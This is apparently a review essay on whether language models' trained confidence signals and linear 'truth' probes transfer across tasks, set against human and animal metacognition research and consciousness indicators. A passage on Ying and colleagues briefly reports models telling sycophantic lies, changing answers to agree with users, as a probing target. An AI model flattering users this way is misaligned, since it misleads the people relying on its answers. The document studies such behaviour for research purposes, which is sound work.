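The researchers would also remove the pattern and measure how well each kind of response still separates right answers from wrong ones. Adding the pattern isn't enough, because a general readiness to commit would also shift every kind of response at once. If they all rely on a single signal, AUROC should fall towards 0.5 for ratings, comparisons, refusals and bets. If it fell for ratings but not for comparisons, the comparisons must have been using something else.

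Repeating the test after training the model only to rate its confidence would show what that training changes. If the pattern now separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, but the model's comparisons were no better, then the training had improved the signal without teaching the model to use it for comparing, which is the second reading. If the pattern separated them no better than before, the training had changed only how the model reports its confidence, and there was no improvement in the signal that could carry over to the comparisons.

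## Finding out which internal signal transfers in language models

When a language model is trained to report its confidence, its reports can stay informative on a new subject. The model may have learned to recognize its mistakes, or to report something simpler that usually goes along with being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* and concluded that the signal that transfers is a measure of how firmly the model favors one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

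### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

The researchers used ten open models, ranging from 3 billion parameters to 14 billion (Microsoft's phi-4). The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical exam set MedMCQA, and a program that generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five data sets.

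For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to the right option as the model's accuracy on that question. They then trained a copy of the model, together with a probe on its final activations, to predict this accuracy from the question and its options alone, so the confidence estimate came before any answer. The copy lost the ability to answer questions, so in effect one network was predicting the accuracy of another that had started out identical.

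The test questions came from topics left out of training. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the copies trained on subjects such as law and biology, and the test covered computer science, history and philosophy. In arithmetic, the training covered addition, subtraction and harder multiplication, and the test covered multiplication by a one-digit number.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation on the test topics was 0.73. Some of the gain may come from a change in measurement, since the researchers asked the models for a percentage in words before training and used the probe afterwards.

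### Accuracy and output consistency

The researchers compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Consistency is 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the probabilities pᵢ that the model gives them. H is highest when the model favors no option. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, one of which is right. Its accuracy is 0.01. With natural logarithms, H is 0.97 × 0.030 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386, so the consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386 = 0.88.

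| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that reported its consistency would report the same confidence in the first two rows, although it is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other.

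Qwen3.5-9B behaved much like this on the medical test topics. Its trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. It was very confident on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score expected from guessing, although its true accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

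Confidence that tracks consistency could easily pass a minimal transfer test, because the answers a competent model gives consistently are usually right. But like agreement among repeated answers, it misses the mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Distance from the training questions

Yax and colleagues suspected that arithmetic was different because its topics are so similar. To check this, they tested every trained copy on all five data sets. The table's last column is the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

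| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medicine | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | All five data sets | −0.13 |

Each of the 38,581 test questions was also compared with its 100 nearest training questions to measure similarity. Confidence was closer to accuracy on questions similar to the training data and closer to consistency on dissimilar ones. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of that correlation may reflect other differences between arithmetic and the other subjects.

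Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. On MMLU-Pro and medicine, it later began to follow accuracy too, but only on the training questions and never on the test topics.

The researchers repeated the experiments with the probe halfway through the network, because consistency might have been easy to learn only at the end, where the activations directly determine the probabilities of the options. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and the advantage of accuracy over consistency on arithmetic almost disappeared (+0.02). Confidence still followed consistency on the other subjects, so information about consistency must be present well before the model's output.

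These comparisons show which of two quantities the confidence resembles more, but it could also reflect something else. A sharper test would check whether, among questions a model answers equally consistently, its confidence is higher on the ones it gets right. If it isn't, only consistency transferred.

### First-person and third-person metacognition

Yax and colleagues describe a model's ability to follow its consistency as a form of first-person metacognition, because the model reads off a property of its own state. That property exists for any question, which would explain why the skill is quick to learn and works on new subjects. They compare following accuracy to third-person metacognition. The model learns which topics it does well on by seeing its results on many practice questions, as a teacher marking its work could. This knowledge transfers poorly, since a good record in arithmetic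 does little to predict a score in ophthalmology.

The consistency signal is "first-person" only in the weak sense that someone who sees just the question can't work it out. Anyone who can see the probabilities of the options can calculate it without training anything.

The researchers think consistency generalizes because a model has access only to what it has learned, not to the truth. Its training text contains errors, so it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with the same internal signal for both. They also argue informally that no finite system can have perfect self-knowledge, because a full description of the system's limits would have to fit inside the system and also describe itself. But this argument rules out only perfect self-knowledge, so a better signal than consistency could still exist, such as one that reflects how much the training text disagreed about a claim.

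### The same pattern in human perception

People's confidence may also reflect self-consistency, meaning how likely they would be to give the same answer if they saw the same thing again. Caziot and Mamassian (2021) propose this in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*. They argue that observers can't compare their answers with the true state of the world, and can't easily judge an answer wrong just after giving it, because they would have given a different one if they had thought so.

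In a confidence forced choice, 16 people judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right of vertical and whether a colored patch was red or green. Just before each patch, another one appeared for half a second to bias what they saw. After a patch that tilts strongly left, one that tilts very slightly left can look vertical, or even tilted right.

People were least confident about patches that looked close to vertical, rather than patches that actually were. Measured in units of each person's sensory noise, the biasing patch shifted people's answers about tilt by 0.80 and their confidence by 0.89. For color, the shifts were 2.14 and 1.78. Neither difference between answers and confidence was significant. In a second experiment, the researchers created a bias by showing mostly left-tilted or mostly right-tilted patches for a while, and confidence about tilt again moved with the answers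 (0.57 compared with 0.62). The equivalent procedure for color didn't bias people's answers, so it couldn't test whether confidence moves with them.

The participants received no feedback, so they couldn't learn that the biasing patches were misleading them. The experiments therefore show that people don't notice such a bias unaided. With practice and feedback, they might learn to correct for it, which would be the human version of third-person metacognition.

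The two studies also define consistency differently. Suppose one model splits its probability equally between two of four options, while another assigns 0.5 to one option and divides the rest equally among the other three. Both would give their most likely answer half the time, but by the formula that Yax and colleagues use, the first model's consistency is 0.50 and the second's is 0.10. With two options, as in the human experiments, the measures rise and fall together.

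### Training a probe on one task and testing it on another

Yax and colleagues trained the language model along with the probe, so the training could have created a signal that the original model lacked. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* by leaving the language models unchanged and training only the probe. They had three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answer questions, used another model to mark the answers, and recorded the activations at the end of each answer. They then fitted a weight for each activation (the weights together are called θ) so that the weighted total gave the probability that the answer was right, much as Watson's did. As in the brain-decoding studies, they fitted the probe on one data set and applied it unchanged to the others.

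The weights θ can also be pictured as a direction. As the activations move that way, the probe's estimate that the answer is right goes up. Two probes' directions can be compared by their cosine similarity:

cosine = θ_A·θ_B / (|θ_A| |θ_B|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two probes' matching weights, and |θ| is the length of a direction. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are orthogonal (at right angles). If models had a single internal signal for correctness, we might expect probes trained on different tasks to find similar directions.

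The seven data sets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and math. Probes transferred between similar sets, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, whose probe directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Most other pairs had similarities below 0.5, and a probe trained on one set did much worse on the other than a probe trained on that other set. Neither training on six sets and testing on the seventh nor using a more complex probe closed the gap. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "geometries of truth", each specific to a task.

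"Nearly orthogonal" overstates how far apart these directions are, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of the paper's main model would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found much better transfer. They trained probes on simple true or false statements about topics such as cities and chemical symbols. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", exam questions, trivia and questions about a passage. They ranked answers to exam questions better than probes trained on exam questions did. When the model answered trivia questions 20 times each, 55% of all its answers were right, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted.

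Part of the disagreement comes from the standard for success. Bao and colleagues counted a probe as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, while Azizian and colleagues compared each probe with the best probe for the new task. A probe can meet the first standard and fail the second, which is harder, and the transfer criterion is closer to the first. Another difference is that Bao and colleagues trained on clean statements written by others. Probes trained on a model's own answers may pick up more of the quirks of a particular data set.

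Bao and colleagues also found that transfer depends on the model. Probes trained on ordinary statements worked on negated ones for none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. Results from small models may therefore understate how much of the internal signal is shared between tasks in larger ones.

### Layer, wording and difficulty

A probe's success can depend on choices that have little to do with whether the model has a general signal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied these choices one at a time, mostly in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

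In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of that kind. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was about 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This would happen if the probe had learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. Someone who tested only an early layer would have concluded that the model had no general signal.

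Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the directions, and for simple facts the old and new directions were almost at right angles. The question helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without such a question, but with one its average AUROC on them was 0.96.

Task difficulty limited transfer more. A probe trained on whether two cities are both in a given country scored 0.57 when the model had to count how many of five cities were. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82 on them, so the model's activations did contain the information. But on three-step arithmetic, even a probe trained on that task scored only 0.59 with the added question. There was hardly any signal to transfer, at least in a form that a linear probe could read, so a failure to transfer there is weak evidence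 about generality. Testers should always report how well a probe trained on the new task does.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, show that a simple method can easily find the wrong feature. They took the average difference between a model's activations after a right answer and after no answer. This direction was very consistent across questions, but in three small models it was worse at picking the right answer than the models' own word probabilities. It mostly detected that an answer was present. Comparing right answers with the average of the wrong answers instead gave a much better direction from only 50 questions.

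A direction found this way on ARC-Challenge science questions improved accuracy on most exam subjects but lowered it by 11 to 27 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most natural ending to a passage. It also didn't help when the model answered trivia questions in its own words. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, because the calibration answers were short and uniform.

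Their results also show that a low cosine similarity between two directions doesn't rule out transfer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for ARC-Challenge and high-school biology had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points. The biology direction came from only a few examples and gave no improvement on its own subject, so it was probably too noisy for the low cosine to be informative.

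### What a failed probe leaves open

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probe may fail to transfer because it missed the general signal. Suppose that on every task, one activation, *s*, is 1 when a model's answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. Another, *a*, reflects the length of the answer. On a set of trivia questions, short answers happen to be right and long ones wrong, so *a* is 2 for right answers and −2 for wrong ones. A probe trained on these questions might then learn the score 2*a* + *s*.

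On math problems, length may be unrelated to correctness, so a varies at random, say with a standard deviation of 3. A correct answer raises the probe's score by 2, but the random part of the score has a standard deviation of 6, so the AUROC is only about 0.59. A probe that used s alone would make no mistakes.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. In the examples used to fit a probe, the true answer always matched the answer the model's instructions called for, so the probe could have learned either. A probe fitted on examples where the two sometimes differed recovered the true answer perfectly from the same activations.

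Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction, and on several kinds of lying. Probes trained on any one of the five transferred well to the others, but they barely beat chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. The researchers conclude that the model has both general and specific directions.

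The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes predicted transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56). A version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more had an R² of 0.98. This version amounts to the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test items, so its success is not surprising. It also requires a probe trained on the new task, so it can help explain a failure but can't be used to predict one in advance.

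The success of the joint probe is weaker evidence for a shared signal than it looks. If correctness showed up only in activation a on trivia and only in b on math, a probe that added a and b could work on both tasks even though they shared no signal. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their data sets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes.

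Holding out a task is a better test, because a sum of task-specific signals should fail on a task that contributed nothing to it. Azizian and colleagues trained on six data sets and found large drops in performance on a seventh. But Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and three others in which probes trained on more than 40 data sets generalized well to new tasks. Variety in training may matter here, as it seemed to for Brown's monkeys, but a larger collection is also more likely to include data sets that resemble the new task.

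Even if a direction transfers to every domain, the model may not use it. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along directions specific to one kind of truth, most of them slightly increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones on factual questions, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and the general direction also included sycophancy, which has little to do with factual recall. If the result holds up, a person could use the general signal to monitor the model even though the model itself doesn't use it.

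## What passing or failing the test shows

If an engineer can read a general signal of correctness that the model doesn't use, then finding a signal that transfers doesn't show that the model monitors itself. The transfer criterion could also wrongly exclude systems that do monitor themselves.

### A monitor that works in one domain only

Suppose a hospital program reads chest X-rays, uses its own record of mistakes to estimate the chance that each reading is wrong, and sends doubtful films to a doctor. Its estimates are worthless on knee X-rays. That failure seems irrelevant to whether the program has metacognition in the ordinary sense, because it still evaluates its own performance on chest films and acts on the result.

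Few researchers claim that transfer is necessary for metacognition. Masset and colleagues come closest, while Shea and Frith argue only that a mind reasons better when its confidence is comparable across domains.

Transfer is more useful as evidence, because it can expose a program whose confidence depends only on how blurry a film is. But a tester could also get this evidence from chest films alone. Engineers could damage the part of the program that detects shadows in the left lung, without changing the films or the part that estimates confidence. If confidence then fell on the films the program now misreads and stayed the same on the others, it would be tracking the program's ability rather than the film's appearance. The damage has to be selective, because a program that became less confident about everything would look well calibrated after general damage.

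A program that passed this test and failed on knees would have metacognition about chest X-rays.

### People who monitor one domain badly

The patients with prefrontal damage whom Fleming and colleagues tested judged their perception badly but their memory normally. To measure how uneven each person was, the researchers took the difference between the logarithms of the two M-ratios, ignoring its sign:

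index = |log M_perception − log M_memory|

The index averaged 1.09 in patients with prefrontal damage, which means that one M-ratio is about three times the other. It averaged 0.38 in people without brain damage, which means a ratio of about one and a half. Patients with temporal lobe damage averaged 0.67 and did not differ significantly from the prefrontal group. Noise also raises the index, since two noisy scores will differ even in someone who monitors both domains equally well.

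A patient whose confidence did not indicate whether their perceptual judgments were correct would fail the criterion. They could still decide sensibly which memories to trust, so it would be strange to say that they had lost metacognition altogether.

A defender of the criterion can reply that it should require only a common format, not equal ability. A patient's poor confidence about perception could still be on the same scale as their good confidence about memory, like the imprecise thermometer that reads in Celsius. This reply accounts for most of the patients, but it changes the criterion from requiring that confidence stay informative to requiring that it be comparable across domains. The imagined patient's perceptual confidence would be uninformative, like a broken thermometer, so no comparison could show that it was still on the same scale.

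Young children are also a problem for the reply. Four- and five-year-olds struggle to compare confidence in a memory with confidence in a perception, although children of about that age have informative confidence on each kind of task. If they lack a common format for confidence, they would fail the revised criterion even though they monitor their performance on both tasks.

### Confidence that depends on the activity

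The philosopher Joëlle Proust gives a reason to expect some unevenness. In *How does metacognition work?*, she considers someone who feels that she knows a name but can't retrieve it. On Proust's account, the brain has no access to the missing name and instead predicts success from features of the search, such as how quickly neural activity starts and how coherent it is. In rats making perceptual decisions, lasting incoherence predicts failure.

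These cues exist only once the activity has begun, so she calls metacognition "activity-dependent". A person who has never tried a task has no cues from it.

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, says that an agent has to learn how likely it is to succeed at a type of task, how to adjust its confidence to the cues on each trial, and how sure it has to be before accepting a trial, given the rewards. An agent can't fully learn its success rate on a new task from experience with old ones, so we should expect its confidence to be badly calibrated at first, even if it monitors itself well. It might still rank its answers correctly if a familiar cue, such as speed, also works in the new task.

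Proust's view is therefore hard to reconcile with a criterion that requires calibration to transfer without learning, but easier to reconcile with one that requires ranking. She doesn't reject a common format, since she thinks conscious feelings of confidence provide a common currency for decisions. Mazancieux and colleagues reach a similar position from the evidence on people, favoring weak domain generality.

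### Why output entropy passes too easily

An image classifier produces a confidence signal for any picture. Suppose its only labels are "tabby", "lynx" and "fox", and it is given a photograph of a zebra. If its scores for the labels are 5, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. Their entropy is low, and the consistency formula used by Yax and colleagues gives 0.88. Both measures indicate high confidence, although none of the possible answers is right.

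The confidence signal has the same form for every input, with no added self-monitoring. The criterion also requires confidence to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong, but a system can often meet this requirement without monitoring itself either.

Take a system that sorts pictures into two equally common categories, and suppose that signal detection theory describes it, with the cutoff halfway between the two bell curves. If the evidence on a trial is a distance x from the cutoff, then:

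P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′x))

| Distance from the cutoff | P(right) when d′ = 2 | P(right) when d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% |

Whenever d′ is above zero, answers further from the cutoff are more often right. A system with any skill on the new pictures can therefore give informative confidence about them just by reporting this distance. With two labels, the entropy of a classifier's output gives the same information, because it falls as the distance grows.

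The result depends on the cutoff still being in the right place for the new pictures. If they shifted both curves upward by 1.5, with d′ still at 2 and the cutoff unchanged, an "upper category" answer at a distance of 1 from the cutoff would be right only 27% of the time, down from 88%. Passing is still an achievement, but it may show only that the system's first-order skill carried over.

### Broad training that looks like transfer

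A system can also pass because its training covered more than the tester realized. A language model might have learned fifty separate rules for judging its reliability, one for each of fifty subjects. If a tester tries veterinary medicine, which wasn't among them, the rule for human medicine might work well enough. After several such tests, the model would seem to have one general monitor rather than fifty separate rules.

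A hospital may not care about the difference as long as the confidence is useful for its patients, but it matters for predicting what happens on a subject unlike any of the fifty. A tester can test for the difference by plotting AUROC against distance from the training questions, with difficulty held constant. If AUROC falls to 0.5 as the questions get less familiar, the model probably has a patchwork of rules. If it levels off above 0.5, something more general remains, though it may be quite simple. In the ten models trained to predict their own accuracy, what carried over was mostly output consistency, which is the same as the entropy signal.

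Banning broad training would be unfair, because adults have had it too. Proust points out that feeling uncertain at the right times takes years of practice.

### Possible repairs and what they cost

One repair is to require that the signal guide new decisions. The classifier's 0.976 doesn't guide any decision by itself, whereas a monkey that weighs its uncertainty against a reward seems to be using that uncertainty. In one experiment that Proust describes, monkeys accumulated tokens on a screen and lost them all if they made a mistake. Before answering, they could cash in their tokens, but they then had a time-out. They cashed in mostly when they were uncertain.

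But a programmer could also give the classifier a rule for cashing in. The tester then has to decide whether the rule is part of the system. If it is, almost any classifier can pass after a few minutes' work. If only decisions that the system works out for itself count, some children will fail. Proust describes a study of children aged about three and a half who learned pairs of animals and objects, then tried to remember them and rated their confidence on a row of five smileys. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered, but they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had remembered correctly.

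Another repair is to separate the system's own errors from hard questions by requiring lower confidence on wrong attempts than on right attempts at the same question. This excludes a fixed classifier only because it always gives the same output for the same picture, so it never gets one picture both right and wrong. A noisy classifier whose confidence is the distance of its evidence from the cutoff would pass without any additional monitor. Suppose its evidence for one picture averages 1 unit above the cutoff, with a standard deviation of 1. It is right 84% of the time, and its evidence is on average 1.29 units from the cutoff when it is right and 0.53 when it is wrong.

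A tester could go further and require confidence to be more informative than the distance from the cutoff, which means requiring an M-ratio above 1. In the lesion study, people without brain damage averaged below 1 for perception, so a typical healthy adult would fail.

Proust excludes simple systems on different grounds. Peter Carruthers objects that if predicting and correcting one's own processing were enough for metacognition, the systems that control movement would qualify too. Proust replies that metacognition is control by the whole agent, applies to activities aimed at getting information, and works through conscious feelings the agent can follow or ignore. Squinting to see better can therefore express metacognition, but the narrowing of the pupil in bright light can't, because its function is to protect the eye. Her account also excludes the automatic weighting of sight and touch,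 although Shea and Frith treat the reliability of each sense as a metacognitive quantity when the brain uses it for this weighting.

This would exclude the classifier, unless it has conscious feelings. But it would also make the test very hard to run, since researchers disagree about how to detect such feelings in a monkey, let alone in a language model. And metacognition could no longer be used as evidence of consciousness, because a tester would have to establish consciousness first.

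Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, separates processes that monitor and control other processes from processes that represent them as mental states. He thinks that a monkey in a memory test could follow a rule such as "take the test only if X was on the screen", using whatever image it has in working memory. Because working memory serves many tasks, a monkey could apply such rules widely without representing its own mind. This raises the same difficulty as Perner's challenge about judging the trial instead of oneself. Carruthers also predicted that people who have trouble thinking about minds would still opt out sensibly but judge their own uncertainty less well, and the later result with autistic adults fits this.

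Requiring a system to represent its own mental states would answer the challenge, but it would probably exclude monkeys and infants. Proust cites a study in which 12- and 18-month-olds searched longer for a hidden toy after pointing to the right box than after pointing to the wrong one. This requirement would also make transfer unnecessary, since a system that represented its uncertainty about only one task would qualify.

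### Four cases

The table applies the criterion to four kinds of system. "Partly met" means the system passes only in some studies, or only after practice. The monkey is a rhesus monkey that has learned to opt out or bet, and researchers have fine-tuned the language model's stated confidence.

| System | New content | New task | New use | Comparing confidence across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image classifier | Partly met: its output is informative if its skill carries over | Failed: its labels are fixed | Failed: someone has to program each use | Failed: it has only one task |
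| Trained monkey | Met: it declines tests it would fail even when the pictures change daily | Partly met: immediate in some experiments, only after several tasks in another | Untested: researchers taught it each response | Untested: no known study offered the choice |
| Adult human | Met: confidence is informative about many subjects | Partly met: informative in an unfamiliar game, after brief practice with feedback | Met: people can pick the surer of two decisions without feedback | Met: mixing sight and hearing caused no clear loss |
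| Fine-tuned language model | Partly met: ranking improves on some new subjects and hardly at all on others | Partly met: training on trivia helped with science reasoning | Partly met: stated confidence affects whether a model answers, but learning to rate did little for choosing between questions | Untested after fine-tuning: one ordinary model was surer of its poor logic answers than of its good reading answers |

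Testing confidence on new content doesn't distinguish the classifier from the language model, though it is the easiest change to test and the one most studies of language models make. Tests of new uses and comparisons across tasks are more revealing, but most of the gaps in the table are in those tests.

How much a result shows depends on the test. In an invented example, a tester starts out 50% sure that a system monitors itself. If self-monitoring systems pass a new-content test 90% of the time, and skilled systems that don't monitor themselves pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises the tester's estimate only to 53%. If the pass rates on a test that compares confidence across tasks were 70% and 10%, a pass would raise the estimate to 88%, and a failure would lower it to 25%.

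A failure can also come from a badly set threshold, as with Brown's monkeys, or from a task with no signal to transfer.

### Metacognition as an indicator of consciousness

Some researchers look for metacognition in AI systems because certain theories link it to consciousness. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) describes how to derive indicators from neuroscientific theories and use them to adjust how likely it seems that a particular system is conscious. The method doesn't require any single theory to be right.

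One such theory, perceptual reality monitoring, starts from the fact that activity in the visual system can come from the world, imagination or random noise. It holds that a perception becomes conscious when a monitoring mechanism classes it as reliable. The resulting indicator is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise.

This indicator is narrower than the transfer criterion. The monitor assesses whether a signal reflects the world rather than whether an answer is right, and the indicator doesn't require it to work for memory or arithmetic. For example, a generative adversarial network pairs a network that generates pictures with another that learns to tell them from real ones. The second network arguably does some of what the indicator describes, and it could do so for faces alone.

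Supporters of the theory say that today's AI systems fall short because the theory also requires the monitor to feed a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. A further indicator is therefore that the system is an agent whose beliefs and actions draw on one another, with a strong disposition to believe what the monitor classes as real. People have this disposition even when they know better. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them.

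This indicator requires generality in whatever uses the monitor's output. A monitor that served only vision could meet it if its output could affect any belief or plan. The indicator most closely matches the table's column for new uses, and nothing in it corresponds to the column for new tasks. It would exclude the X-ray program, whose low confidence ratings can only send a film to a doctor.

Global workspace theory comes closer to requiring comparable confidence, because different parts of the mind need a common language to share information. But the usual indicators from that theory concern specialized modules, a limited workspace, broadcasting and attention, and none involves confidence. Shea and Frith's proposal that everything in the workspace carries a confidence estimate would add this condition. An AI system could then have a workspace but lack the confidence estimates they think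 a good one needs.

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, argue against judging all artificial systems by one set of tests. They propose evaluating awareness, meaning a system's abilities to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, as a more practical alternative to evaluating consciousness. They point out that crows are social and most octopuses live alone in the sea, so the two need different information and succeed in different ways. A fair evaluation has to take such differences into account, including those between a swarm of delivery robots and a language model.

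Their argument, applied to confidence, would favor the X-ray program. The program would be judged on chest films, which it was built to read, and failing on knees would show the limits of its scope without disqualifying it. Meertens and colleagues still value generality, though, and want evaluations to compare systems' abilities using profiles with several dimensions. One of these dimensions could be "notices its own errors".

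Their case rests partly on the claim that most current AI systems are specialized. That claim fits delivery robots better than general-purpose language models, which people consult about medicine, law and arithmetic. Whether such a model's confidence carries over between subjects is part of how well it does its ordinary job.
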